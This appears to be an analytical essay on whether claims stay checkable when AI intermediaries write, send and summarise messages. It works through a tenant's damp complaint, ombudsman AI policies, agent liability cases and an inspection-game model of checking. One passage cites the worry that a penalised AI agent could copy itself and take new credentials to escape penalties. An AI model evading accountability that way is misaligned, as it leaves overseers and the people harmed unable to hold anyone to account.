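# Whether people who act through AI intermediaries could still check one another's claims, and how to measure it

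## What it takes to check a claim, and what an AI intermediary changes

A claim is a statement that a person or organisation wants another party to accept and act on. For example, a tenant reports damp, a company describes a product, or a ministry announces that waiting times have fallen. Checking a claim means finding out who is responsible for it and whether it is true, with some consequence if it is false.

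AI systems now write, send, read and summarise many of these claims. Researchers call this AI-mediated communication, which *Delegating Before Learning* (Ren and Cho, 2026) describes as communication in which an intelligent agent alters, adds to or generates messages for a communicator. The system is an AI intermediary, and the person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Some writers forecast layered representation, a world in which the AI intermediaries of people, firms and governments deal mainly with one another. Whether people could still check one another's claims in such a world depends on what checking requires.

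For example, a tenant of a housing association, a common kind of social landlord in England, might complain, "My flat has had damp since March." Her sentence contains two claims. Anyone with a moisture meter can test whether the flat is damp, but checking when the damp began depends on memory and records. The date matters because it shows how long the landlord left the problem alone.

### Four conditions

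Checking her sentence takes identity, evidence, cost and scrutiny, and any one of them can go missing while the others hold.

Identity means that someone identifiable is accountable for the claim. If a note about damp in flat 12 is anonymous, a surveyor can still visit and measure the wall, but nobody can ask the writer about March or hold them to the answer.

The evidence also has to be available. Suppose the tenant gives her name and a conscientious surveyor comes, but the landlord's staff never logged her call in the spring and a decorator has since painted the wall. The date stays unknown even though everyone is willing to find out.

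It also matters what people lose if they are caught making a false claim. A landlord could answer every report of damp by blaming the tenant for drying laundry indoors and, if an inspection proved this wrong, only have to make the repair it already owed. The landlord would then have reason to blame the tenant even though the claim was easy to disprove. Landlords face this temptation in practice. Murphy (2026), in *Landlords warned over legal duties on damp and mould complaints*, reported calls for them to investigate properly instead of automatically attributing damp to tenants' behaviour.

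Checking a claim takes both skill and motive, and these often belong to different people. For example, a tenant may badly want to know why her wall is wet but may not be able to tell penetrating damp from condensation. The landlord's surveyor can tell the difference but may have little motive to look closely, because the landlord pays for the survey.

A claim may go unchecked because nobody could check it, or because the people who could didn't. We can tell which once someone has a reason to try. If a competent surveyor can settle the cause of damp in a rented home as soon as someone asks, the claim could have been checked all along. The two problems also need different remedies. A landlord with no records needs to start keeping them, while one with good records and inspectors who don't check needs to give the inspectors time or a reason to look.

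Not checking a claim is often sensible. Diners rely on health codes instead of vetting the cook, an example *AI and Trust* (Schneier, 2023) uses to illustrate the impersonal trust that large societies depend on. This works as long as somebody inspects the kitchens. But people who stop checking can lose the ability to check. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people whose job was to check automated recommendations came to accept them without scrutiny, and in which better-performing systems left their supervisors less prepared to take over. Likewise, a landlord may stop keeping repair logs if nobody ever asks for them.

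### Accountability

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) mentions a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of accountability. The most useful definition for checking claims is the narrow one in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007). In this definition, an actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, meaning a particular person or body. The forum can ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

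Publishing everything on a website does not satisfy this definition, because no particular forum has to examine it. The forum does not need the power to punish. Bovens chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" partly to include ombudsmen, many of whom cannot formally penalise anyone but still secure redress. England's social tenants have a fairly strong forum by that standard, since the Housing Ombudsman makes the final decision on disputes between residents and member landlords, according to its *Business Plan 2026-27* (2026).

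The landlord must explain itself to the ombudsman, but the tenant has no comparable duty. Lesley Horton of the Property Ombudsman, a separate body that handles complaints about property agents, said it would not make complainants declare their use of AI. Its codes bind agents and not consumers, Horton explained in The Negotiator's *Consumers won’t have to declare use of AI, rules Ombudsman*. South Oxfordshire District Council, by contrast, asks people who prepare submissions with AI to declare it, review the text and accept full responsibility for the content.

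### Degrees of mediation

How much an AI intermediary changes depends on what its principal leaves to it. *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication* (2025) separates two scales that are easy to run together: how much the system alters a message, and how far it acts without the sender's supervision. A heavy rewrite can be harmless if the sender reads it closely. One altered date in a message that nobody reads can decide a case. On the tenant's side, the degrees look like this:

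| Degree | What the AI system does | What the tenant knows when the landlord receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing | Corrects the spelling and tone of her own text | Every statement, since she wrote them |
| Drafting | Writes the complaint from a short instruction, for her to read and send | Whatever she noticed while reading |
| Sending unread | Writes the complaint and sends it | That a complaint has gone out |
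| Negotiating | Trades arguments and offers with the landlord's side | The limits she set |
| Deciding | Accepts a repair date or a settlement for her | The outcome, if the system reports it |

Students whom Ren and Cho interviewed about their academic messages described a similar range. At one end, the system corrected the student's text. At the other, it worked out what to say and wrote the message. Somewhere in between, the student went from writing the message to reviewing it. Some students sent the generated text unchanged. Those who checked it asked whether it looked like AI and whether it sounded like them, but neither question is about whether the message is true. The analysis drew on six interviews, so it shows that some students do this but not how common it is.

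People also choose the degree of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, since a developer can make even a very capable agent stop regularly for the user's feedback. Wang and colleagues reached a compatible result from 695 publicly reported incidents. They sorted the failures into 12 kinds and found every kind at both low and high autonomy. What a person could know, stop or undo depended on how much the agent completed between points of human involvement. The high-autonomy cases included irreversible actions and harm to people who had never used the agent. Public incident reports cannot give failure rates, but they suggest that assessing how good the model is is not enough.

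### The damp complaint with people only

In June the tenant telephones her landlord. Manningham Housing Association's *Damp, Mould and Condensation* (2026), a summary of one social landlord's procedure, sets out the next steps. Staff speak with her, ask for photographs, book an inspection and open a folder for the property. A competent inspector records findings and works out whether the cause is a leak, rising or penetrating damp, condensation, a ventilation problem or a defect in the building. For a potentially significant hazard, the landlord has 10 working days to investigate. It must give the tenant a written summary within three working days of finishing and, if it finds a significant hazard, begin repairs within five. Somebody returns six weeks after the work to confirm that the cause has gone. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Social tenants get stronger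 protections from unsafe homes* (2026) gives similar limits for fire risks and unsafe structures, with 10 working days to investigate and five more to make the home safe.

Identity is easy to establish here. The landlord knows its tenant, and the caller is the person who remembers March, so the call handler can ask her which room it was and whom she told at the time. The evidence about the wall also holds.

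Suppose the surveyor then blames condensation, and the tenant disagrees and takes the dispute to the ombudsman. The landlord now stands to lose something if its account is false. The tenant risks little beyond a wasted visit. The caseworker has no stake in the outcome and knows the rules, but has to work from the file.

Files are often poor. *Awaab's Law insight report* (Smith, 2026) summarises the Housing Ombudsman's first decisions under Awaab's Law, which obliges social landlords to deal with hazards such as damp. In 78% of the cases the landlord could not show that it had met the applicable requirements, and it met all of them in only 7%. Poor record keeping made it difficult to establish what had happened and when. These disputes had gone as far as a formal decision, so they probably make landlords in general look worse than they are. Still, the March date can be impossible to establish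 even when no AI is involved.

### The same complaint with three AI intermediaries

A version in which each party has an AI intermediary is hypothetical, but parts of it already exist. Partington (2026), in *AI fuelling rise in overblown and inaccurate tenant complaints, agents warn*, reported that letting agents were getting long AI-generated complaints instead of telephone calls and short messages. One agent, Greg Tsuman, described using AI to summarise these letters while people still wrote the replies. Horton told The Negotiator that the Property Ombudsman uses AI to help manage its complaints. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), which settles disputes with financial firms, has asked for clear expectations about cases "where no human is involved", such as a consumer's AI agent dealing directly with a firm's chatbot.

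The tenant tells her assistant that the bedroom is damp again and asks it to get the landlord to fix it. The assistant finds a photo of a dark patch, taken in March, among her pictures. It writes a three-page letter that includes the words "damp since March" and sends it without her reading it. Her name is on the letter, so the landlord knows whom to contact, but the landlord cannot tell whether she meant to say that the damp began in March.

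*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes this gap. A tribunal held an airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. If the same reasoning were applied to a customer's agent, the question would be whether the customer authorised the statement, and organisations' current procedures for taking on customers produce no evidence either way. Traceability, the share of claims that someone can trace to a named principal who confirms authorising them, can therefore fall even when every letter carries a name. It also matters whose recollection the letter contains, because the tenant's may be most of the evidence for the March date. The Financial Ombudsman Service prefers to hear consumers' experiences in their authentic voice.

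The landlord's agent finds an old note about ventilation in the case tracker and replies within a minute that the likely cause is condensation. The evidence is still within reach, since the wall is as wet and as easy to measure as before, but nobody visits to scrutinise it. With other settings, the same agent could search every past contact for the first mention of damp and book a surveyor that afternoon, which would be better than what many of the landlords in Smith's figures did.

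The ombudsman's system then sorts the file and condenses it to "tenant reports damp since March, landlord found condensation." This summary presents the landlord's guess as a finding and an inference from a photograph as the tenant's testimony. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) ethics and transparency policy* (2026), from PHSO, the British ombudsman for health and government services, identifies a similar risk, that a caseworker will rely on an inaccurate AI summary without checking it. The policy bars AI from deciding complaints that have passed the initial sorting stage. Trained staff must validate any output before it enters formal casework, and the organisation must log all prompts and outputs. Under rules like these, the caseworker can open the original letter and see the photograph, but might not do so when busy.

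An AI intermediary makes it harder to deter false claims with penalties. The Irish Office of the Ombudsman's *Policy on the Use of AI tools to prepare material for correspondence* makes complainants responsible for the accuracy and honesty of their documents even if AI helped. But a penalty deters whoever chooses the words, and this tenant did not choose them. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests holding the provider responsible when an agent exceeds its authority or fails to keep required logs, and the account holder responsible for fraudulent instructions. A date that the assistant inferred, with no one intending to deceive, fits neither description well. The tenant also has to deal with an agent that she never appointed. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reports that effects on third parties were clearly visible in 30 of the artifacts in its corpus, but that those people were rarely notified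 or given a way to challenge the act.

### What differs from a lawyer

People have long relied on intermediaries such as lawyers, brokers and press officers. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) observes that nobody can master every subject, so everyone depends on other people's testimony and expertise. Human intermediaries may also send messages their principals never saw, as when a press officer issues a statement that the minister has not read. The case for treating AI differently therefore has to rest on something other than the principal not having seen the message.

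One difference is that a human intermediary has something to lose. *How to Count AIs* (2026) cites the American legal rule that agents are liable for their own civil wrongs. Schneier adds that lawyers, doctors and accountants have legal duties to act in their clients' interests, whereas a commercial AI assistant may secretly work for the company that owns it. People also can't easily escape penalties by changing their identity. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) calls this "identity friction" and warns that a penalized AI agent could copy itself and get new credentials.

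Schneier proposes regulating the people and companies behind the software, since for now some human is always responsible. *How to Count AIs* argues that this is not enough because agents will pursue goals in ways their principals cannot predict, so the law must also be able to identify the agents and hold them to account. Schneier's position looks sufficient for a damp complaint, since the tenant and landlord both have addresses and neither can vanish by changing software. The argument in *How to Count AIs* has more force where nobody can find the principal.

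A separate problem is that AI intermediaries may make the same errors. A check is independent if its errors differ from those of the system that produced the claim. Two solicitors on opposite sides will usually misread a file in different ways, but three AI intermediaries may run on one model, or on models with overlapping training data and similar objectives. Marchal and colleagues fear that this kind of convergence could harm collective knowledge more generally. If the ombudsman's system tends to read an old photograph just as the tenant's assistant did, its agreement about March adds very little evidence.

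But AI also gives skilled help to people without lawyers. Inside Housing's *Two residents in their 70s use AI to successfully appeal possession order* reports that two social tenants who could not afford lawyers used AI legal software to win an appeal against their housing association. Marchal and colleagues expect agents to help laypeople deal with experts by explaining jargon, looking for conflicts of interest and suggesting questions. The help is uneven, and LandlordZONE's *Landlords using AI cause tribunal hearing headaches* describes tribunal judges finding inaccuracies in submissions that relied on AI. Software can also keep a complete log of what its principal asked for, whereas few telephone calls are recorded that fully. In the damp case, a landlord or ombudsman with the right to see such a log could confirm that the tenant never mentioned March.

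## The argument that personal, corporate and government AIs would come between people

Some writers expect most dealings between people, firms and governments to become like the damp complaint, with an AI intermediary on every side. The fear that nobody could then check anything depends on this prediction being right. Their argument for it has five steps.

1. Having an AI system represent you is useful, because it reads, compares, writes and haggles for far less than a person's time costs. This is an observation for errands such as shopping, and a forecast for disputes and negotiations.
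2. Those who face represented parties adopt AI themselves to keep up. Some firms and agencies already have, so this is partly an observation, but the claim that most will is a forecast.
3. The intermediaries then deal mostly with one another. This is a forecast.
4. People see mainly the summaries that their own intermediaries give them. This is an inference, and it assumes that people rarely look behind a summary.
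5. Responsibility and evidence drop out between the layers, and people can no longer check one another's claims. This is also an inference, and the most disputed part of the argument.

The steps in this argument come from different writers. The AI researcher Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, gives the plainest version of the forecast that personal, corporate and governmental AIs will exist side by side. But Kulveit worries that people would lose influence to firms and states, and does not discuss whether they could check what they were told. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, come closer to that problem. They foresee an internet on which software acting for some people and organisations deals with software acting for others. They warn that once actions pass through chains of agents and platforms,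 it may be technically possible to identify which agent acted even though nobody is accountable for what it did. Neither piece uses the term layered representation. The general forecast is older than both. *The Rise of AI Agents*, a summary of Yuval Noah Harari's 2024 book *Nexus*, describes a shift from networks of people and documents to networks in which computers also communicate with one another.

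### Personal AIs as a remedy

People already use agents to shop. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets AI agents help users choose products and pay for them, as Wilson (2026) reports in *Your next customer may be an AI agent. Is your business ready?* Guillaud (2026), in *Qui pilote les agents ?*, describes how the journalist Emma Roth tested Meta's agent Muse. She gave it access to her email so it could delete messages she didn't need, then linked her Amazon account and asked for clothes in her size. She removed the items she didn't want before confirming the order.

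Selling clothes takes little trust, because the seller needs to be paid and can ignore the customer's reasons for buying. But a tenant who complains about damp needs the landlord to believe a claim about what happened in, say, March. Evidence that AI agents can shop is therefore weak evidence that they can handle disputes.

Yet some keen supporters of personal AIs want people to use them to dispute institutions' decisions. In *Rise of the Knowmebots*, Whitt (2025) calls the systems that large companies and governments train and deploy "Institutional AIs". People can see some of these, such as search engines and smart doorbells. Others help decide who gets a job, a loan or medical treatment, and give the people affected no interface for dealing with them. Whitt wants everyone to have a personal AI that can question and contest such decisions. In a piece written as a Mozilla Fellow, Whitt describes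 how a loan applicant's AI might ask the lender's AI for its specific reasons, assess the same evidence and challenge the result. Whitt would support this with two legal rights, a "right to delegate" decisions about one's online dealings to a trusted third party and a "right to query" institutional systems.

In this proposal, AI intermediaries let people check claims they couldn't check before. A rejected loan applicant today may have no way to examine the lender's reasoning. But both sides' AIs must be able to assess the same evidence, because the lender's explanation is itself a claim. If the lender's AI gives the applicant's AI only a paragraph of reasons, the applicant still can't tell whether the explanation is true.

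Doc Searls, writing for ProjectVRM, counts an AI as personal only if it belongs to the user and runs on the user's own machine. A company's assistant is corporate AI, even if it knows a great deal about its user. Searls expects "our agents + their agents" to work together. For example, a person's agent would offer that person's own privacy terms to a website's agent, replacing the cookie banner. The software would record the agreement, or the site's refusal, and the person would have their own copy of the record if there were a dispute about what they had consented to.

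*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) similarly distinguishes agents that users control from agents that platforms control. Ownership matters for checking because a tenant who relies on someone else's agent has one more party to check. Whitt shares Schneier's worry about assistants that secretly work for someone else, and wants personal AIs to have duties of care and loyalty. Tech Policy Press' *New Perspectives on AI Agentiality and Democracy* also draws on fiduciary law, which covers the duties that fiduciaries such as trustees owe to those they serve. It also discusses Mozilla's idea of "Public AI", built for public purposes to complement corporate systems.

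AI could also strengthen the weaker party, as it did for the two tenants who won their appeal with AI legal software. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, expect agents to challenge unfair charges too, and to find other people with the same grievance. Finding them could improve the evidence. One tenant's memory that the damp started in March is easy to doubt, but if the agents of 40 tenants in the same block compared their accounts and found that it had started that month in most of the flats, the landlord would find the date much harder to dismiss. The tenants would need to have remembered the date independently, however, because 40 letters repeating one agent's guess are no better evidence than one.

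### Pressure to keep up

Wilson tells businesses that they have spent years building systems to serve customers and must now prepare to serve customers' agents. Kulveit argues that anyone who expects each person to have a loyal AI must either explain why companies and states would not have their own or accept that personal AIs would have to deal with institutional ones.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that people might then drop out of the exchange because arrangements run entirely by agents may be faster and more efficient than those that keep a human in the loop. Each handover can look reasonable on its own, and losses such as that of people's ability to direct their own lives hardly show up in a company's risk assessment. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect pressure towards "high-frequency negotiation", by analogy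 with the automated share trading that already runs faster than people can react. Users will want agents that bargain faster if that gets them better deals.

This reasoning fits a retailer better than a housing association. A slow retailer loses customers, but social tenants can't easily switch landlords, and people don't switch ombudsmen to get their complaints read faster. The pressure on public bodies comes mainly from the volume of complaints, for which the institutional records give some evidence. They can also respond in other ways, such as hiring staff or limiting the length of submissions.

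Institutions may also refuse to deal with people's agents. Pattison and colleagues describe an arms race in which platforms block agents and developers find ways round the blocks. Amazon, WhatsApp and the *New York Times* have restricted automated access in their terms of service. A preliminary injunction in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity points towards a rule that an agent needs the platform's permission as well as the user's. If platforms succeed in keeping agents out, firms could have AI intermediaries while their customers have none.

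By contrast, Pattison and colleagues want the law to ordinarily let people who are entitled to use a service do so through an agent. Platforms could restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, and only by the least restrictive means available. Agents would disclose their purpose and whom they act for, and platforms would disclose how they treat agents. With that disclosure, a landlord who received a letter would know that the tenant's assistant had written it, and could ask the tenant about March before relying on the letter.

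### Agents that bargain with agents

The policy researcher Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, welcomes a world in which agents deal with agents. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. It usually isn't, because the parties have to find each other, agree on terms and enforce them. These transaction costs are a standard reason for leaving such conflicts to regulators. Krier expects personal agents to lower the costs so far that private deals become routine.

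In one of Krier's examples, a family has a child with asthma, so its agent broadcasts a high price for diesel trucks to enter the street. A delivery company's agent compares that price with the cost of a detour, then pays or sends the truck another way. If a neighbour in labour needs a fast route to hospital, everyone's agents drop their prices to clear the road.

A family could exaggerate how much it minds diesel fumes, and Krier suggests two ways to discourage this kind of exaggeration. When a developer wants to build in a neighbourhood, each homeowner would privately enter the smallest payment they would accept, and software would turn these figures into one offer for the whole group. Homeowners who overstate their figures risk preventing the deal. If it goes through, everyone receives the same clearing price, so overstating is not supposed to earn a homeowner more. Krier would also tax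 people on the values they claim. An owner who says a house is worth $10 million in order to block a development would pay tax on $10 million.

The tax makes exaggeration expensive. The common price is a weaker safeguard if every homeowner has to agree, because the owner with the highest figure then sets the price and can gain by raising it a little. The larger limitation is that both devices deal with how much people value things, so they can't establish whether the child has asthma or whether the tenant's claim of "damp since March" is true. Krier lets "verified" emergencies through for free, so somebody has to verify them.

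Krier also thinks that bargaining by agents would make powerful people more accountable. A billionaire who wanted to close a public beach for a party would need an agent to make a public, auditable offer to everyone who would lose access, which would leave a better record than a private word with an official. Krier accepts that the billionaire might still try a bribe, but relies on automated auditing to make bribery riskier. Forethought similarly expects near-term AI to make it easier for groups to hold each other to account. A reader commenting on Krier's essay objects that some transaction costs are useful, because people who bother to overcome them show something about their abilities or wishes. The reader's example is job applications, now that AI has made it trivial to send customised CVs in bulk. Formal models of signalling make this problem precise.

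Kulveit and Krier disagree about whether individuals would gain from having AIs represent them. Kulveit argues that someone who sues a large company today can sometimes outsmart it, because the company also has to rely on human brains. If the individual has a cheap model and the company has the best one, running with as much computing power as money can buy, Kulveit expects the individual's representative to lose. Even with equal models, the individual might be at a disadvantage, because a company can design its agents to share information and strategy, while personal agents, each loyal to a different user, may struggle to act together. Krier, by contrast, expects the agents of 10,000 residents to form a coalition almost instantly and name a joint price for a factory's extra emissions.

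Neither essay has data on this. Kulveit's research group tried to study bargaining between AIs experimentally but cut the work almost to nothing for lack of money. Tomašev and colleagues cite preliminary research in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. That research supports Kulveit's point about unequal models but doesn't address whether personal agents could form coalitions.

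*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) divides unequal access to agents into differences in availability, quality and quantity. A tenant may have no agent, a worse one than the landlord's, or only one when the landlord has hundreds. People with few other resources are also likely to depend more on their agents, so a fault or an outage would hurt them more. The paper doesn't treat a widening gap as inevitable, because publicly provided agents could fill in forms and pursue benefits for people who can't get through the bureaucracy now.

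Proposals for narrowing the gap mostly involve public money or public rules. Krier suggests baseline agents for people on low incomes, comparable to public defenders, along with vouchers or credits for computing power. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* calls for broad public access to computing power and independent AI models, common technical standards, and regulation that stops platforms from shutting out competitors. Kulveit thinks personal AIs help a little, but people also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. Krier's scheme also needs a state, because a court must enforce the deal if the delivery company refuses to pay.

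When one side has a more capable agent, that should matter less for checking a fact than for negotiating. A landlord's better model doesn't change whether a wall is wet, and a tenant's cheap agent may read a moisture report well enough. But the stronger side can choose which records to hand over and can make more claims than the other side has time to examine. A free agent for every tenant would help them read the landlord's records, but tenants would still need a right to obtain those records.

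### What people would still see

Even if agents dealt mostly with one another, people could still check the information behind the summaries. A forum post, *Personal agents the first step in emergent AI society*, gives a friendly example of agents dealing with one another. You want to cook for friends, some of whom have allergies or hate certain foods. Today you message each of them. In the future the post describes, your agent asks their agents, then gives you a list of things to avoid and some recipes.

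The list is convenient, but if the entry is only "no nuts", the host can't tell whether a guest dislikes nuts or has a severe allergy to them. The friend's agent might have passed on that detail, and the host's agent might have left it out to keep the list short. In this case the host can easily find out by telephoning the friend.

People may well keep such direct channels, and the argument would then fail at this step, even if they rarely used them. A landlord's agent could handle a thousand routine repairs, and a member of staff could phone the tenant in the few cases where the date matters. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) sets a similarly modest condition. It argues that exchanges between agents remain meaningful as long as human interpretation and accountability enter at some stage.

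Keeping a channel open costs money, though, and an institution may stop paying for one that few people use. Guillaud warns that building the internet for AI agents could make it much less welcoming to humans. Sharp and colleagues see the same danger in public services, where citizens without agents could be at a disadvantage once services are designed as if everyone had one. A telephone number is also of little use if the person who answers sees only the summary and has no power to change the decision.

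People may have less chance to correct an AI's mistakes when it represents them politically. The proposal *One Person, One Bot* would give every citizen an AI delegate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* traces proposals to predict citizens' views with an algorithm back to at least 2018, and criticises the "digital twins" that such schemes create. A person whose views change, or whose twin was wrong from the start, has no chance to step in and correct it. A tenant whose assistant misreports the date will probably find out when the landlord disputes it, but a citizen may never hear that their delegate misstated an opinion in a consultation of thousands.

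Like the diners who rely on health codes, Uber drivers and passengers trust strangers without checking them personally. Schneier attributes this to the company's monitoring and to drivers' and passengers' ratings of each other. Those ratings are useful because they come from people who were in the car. If passengers' AI agents filled them in by default, the scores would be much less informative, even though the system would look the same.

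The speed of AI intermediaries is a harder problem than their summaries. Tomašev and colleagues point out that AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people often won't be able to oversee them as they happen. Someone can still inspect a sample afterwards and reverse a mistaken repair booking, but this helps less if the agent has already accepted a binding settlement.

### Who answers for a claim

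The argument's final step says that responsibility and evidence disappear between the layers. They can disappear separately, and the objections mostly concern responsibility.

Shah (2026) describes how responsibility "scatters" when an automated system harms someone. The vendor can say it only built the software, and the employer can say it only bought it, so the injured person has no one to hold to account. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) predicts that when agents trigger one another's actions, responsibility will also spread across owners, users and designers. Even finding the agent may be difficult, because what looks like a single agent is often a collection of running copies based on several models (*How to Count AIs*).

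Some people would find this confusion useful because they could blame an agent for what it did on their behalf, which is called responsibility laundering. For example, a landlord might say that the system rejected a complaint and no member of staff was involved. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that the people who design and run AI agents might point to the agents' relative autonomy to escape liability.

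Air Canada tried something close to this in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot ruling mentioned earlier. It argued in effect that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after a death in the family, that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket, which the airline's policy did not allow. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's argument, found it liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

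The decision supports those who think that existing law can cope. *Asymmetric Communication* argues that humans set an AI system's objectives and stopping conditions, so accountability "does not migrate" to the system. *Governing AI Agents* quotes the legal scholars Ayres and Balkin, who hold that people should not owe a lower duty of care because they use an AI agent instead of a human one. Both claims concern who ought to be responsible, while Shah describes what happens when an injured person tries to find someone who will accept responsibility. Even when the law is clear, that person can spend months being passed from the vendor to the employer.

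Moffatt's case was also easy in several respects. Only one company was involved, it ran the chatbot on its own website, and Moffatt had read the advice personally and kept a screenshot. If Moffatt's own agent had talked to the chatbot and reported only that a refund would be available later, the airline could have said that the agent had misunderstood, and Moffatt could not have contradicted this from memory. The tribunal would have needed the logs of both systems. It would also have had to decide who bears the loss if the chatbot's answer was correct but the customer's agent summarised it badly. *Moffatt* doesn't settle that question, and a small-claims tribunal's ruling doesn't bind other courts.

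*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives a more positive assessment of ordinary commerce, finding current practices robust despite some early errors by agents. A seller needs to know who the buyer is or who guarantees the payment, and online systems already provide this information. If an agent tries to buy a book that would take its user over a credit limit, the purchase fails. An agent acting on a vague instruction would also have to get through a series of websites that probably require an authenticated user and the ability to pay.

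These safeguards work because a bank can confirm within seconds whether an account has money in it. No comparable institution records when a bedroom wall became damp. Komaitis and Chowdhury want a way to verify which agent is acting, who authorised it, what it may do and for how long. Technical groups are working on identity schemes that would do this. Such a scheme could prove that the tenant had authorised her assistant to complain, but not that the damp began in March.

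Liability can still help indirectly, by encouraging people to keep evidence. A landlord who expects to pay for its agent's false statements has a reason to keep inspection reports and have someone read the replies. The same rule would have less effect on the behaviour of a tenant who did not choose the words.

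## What game theory and simple probability predict about checking

A penalty deters false claims only if somebody checks often enough to catch them, and checking is worthwhile only if some claims are false. Game theorists model this mutual dependence as an inspection game. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) traces the early work to Cold War arms control. Researchers have since applied the game to tax, auditing and pollution.

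### The inspection game

Suppose a landlord compensates tenants for belongings that damp has ruined, and some tenants might invent a claim. Four amounts matter, and the figures here are only for illustration:

- g is what a tenant gains from a false claim that nobody catches (£100).
- F is what the tenant loses if someone catches it (£900).
- c is what a check costs the landlord (£20).
- L is what the landlord loses by accepting a false claim (£400, because it also sends out a repair team for nothing).

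Assume for now that a check always reveals a false claim. Compared with an honest claim that the landlord accepts, the results are:

| | Landlord checks | Landlord accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | Tenant 0, landlord −£20 | Tenant 0, landlord 0 |
| Claim is false | Tenant −£900, landlord −£20 | Tenant +£100, landlord −£400 |

If the landlord checked everything, nobody would lie, and the landlord could then save money by not checking. But people would gain by lying if the landlord never checked. The only stable outcome has some lying and some checking, at rates where neither side would gain by changing. Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium.

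Let p be the share of claims that are false. Checking a claim costs the landlord c, and accepting it unchecked costs pL on average. The landlord is indifferent when c = pL, so p = c/L = 20/400, or 5%. Let q be the share of claims that the landlord checks. A lie earns the tenant g if unchecked and costs the tenant F if checked. The tenant is indifferent between lying and telling the truth when (1 − q)g = qF, so q = g/(g + F) = 100/1,000, or 10%. Because the landlord checks only 10% of claims, 90% of false claims get through.

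Each side's behaviour depends on what the other side stands to gain or lose. Doubling the penalty to £1,800 would leave lying at 5% and let the landlord cut its checks to about 5%. Nobody has to calculate these rates. Kolokoltsov and colleagues also study a version in which people copy others who seem to be doing better. But the game assumes that enough people are willing to lie. If fewer than 5% of tenants were, checking would cost this landlord more than it saved.

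Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, applied the game to ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. The share of passengers to check is the fare divided by the fine. This is the same formula, since a fare dodger saves the fare and pays the fine if caught. Munich's actual figures were close to this. The game also implies that fines should just cover the cost of inspectors, but the city treasurer complained in 1997 that fines covered only about half of it. One of Avenhaus's explanations is that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away in time, and random checks are much less effective when people can spot them in advance.

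Laboratory evidence only partly supports the game's predictions. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people play as potential thieves or inspectors for real money. In equilibrium, raising the punishment would cut inspections from 83% to 20% and leave theft at 50%. Inspections did fall, but so did theft. Penalties therefore seem to deter people more directly than the equilibrium implies, which is encouraging for anyone relying on liability.

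### Tracing, volume and the cost of a check

AI intermediaries could change several of these amounts at once, so it helps to move them one at a time.

Suppose the landlord can stop every false claim it checks but can trace only one liar in three, because the others blame their assistants or use accounts that can't be linked to them. The expected penalty for a caught lie falls from £900 to £300, so the landlord must check 100/(100 + 300), or 25%, of claims to remove the profit from lying. If it could trace nobody, it would have to check every claim, because a liar would lose nothing if caught.

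A check that often misses lies is worse than poor tracing, because a liar who isn't caught keeps the money. Kolokoltsov and colleagues include this case. If a check catches a false claim with probability λ, the share of claims the landlord must check is g/(λ(g + F)), or 30% when λ is one in three. The landlord also has less reason to check, so the share of false claims rises to c/(λL), or 15%. If a check caught fewer than one lie in ten, lying would be profitable even if the landlord checked every claim.

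A rise in the number of claims can do the same damage, even if people are just as honest and the checks are just as good. Suppose the landlord has staff for 12 checks per 100 claims, slightly more than the 10 it needs to deter lying. A lie then loses £20 on average. If assistants make complaining so easy that claims rise 2.7 times, the same 12 checks cover 270 claims, or 4.4 per 100, and a lie earns about £56 on average. A rise of just over 20% would have been enough to make lying profitable. To deter lying again without more checks, the landlord would have to raise the penalty from £900 to £2,150, which is hard to justify when some of the people it catches will have sent letters they never read.

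AI may also make checks cheaper. If the cost of a check falls from £20 to £2, the equilibrium share of false claims falls from 5% to 0.5%, while the share of claims checked stays at 10%. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) tested a similar change with 200 people by giving inspectors stronger incentives. Theft fell, as the theory predicts. Inspections also rose, although the theory predicts no change. Cheaper checks might therefore both reduce false claims and increase checking.

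The pessimistic and optimistic forecasts about AI can be compared on the same £240 budget, which buys 12 checks at £20 each or 120 at £2 each. The 120 checks would cover 44% of the 270 claims. The landlord would break even at just under £8.90 a check. The outcome depends on whether the cost of checking falls about as fast as the number of claims grows. That may happen for claims that software can compare with a bank record or a repair log, but probably not for claims that require a surveyor to visit.

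Cheap checks can also wrongly reject honest people. Suppose a landlord uses a £2 check that catches every lie but also rejects 10% of true claims. If 5% of claims are false, 100 checks would catch five liars and wrongly reject nine or ten honest tenants. If only 0.5% are false, the landlord would wrongly reject about 20 honest tenants for every liar caught. Someone then has to review the rejections, which adds to the cost of the check.

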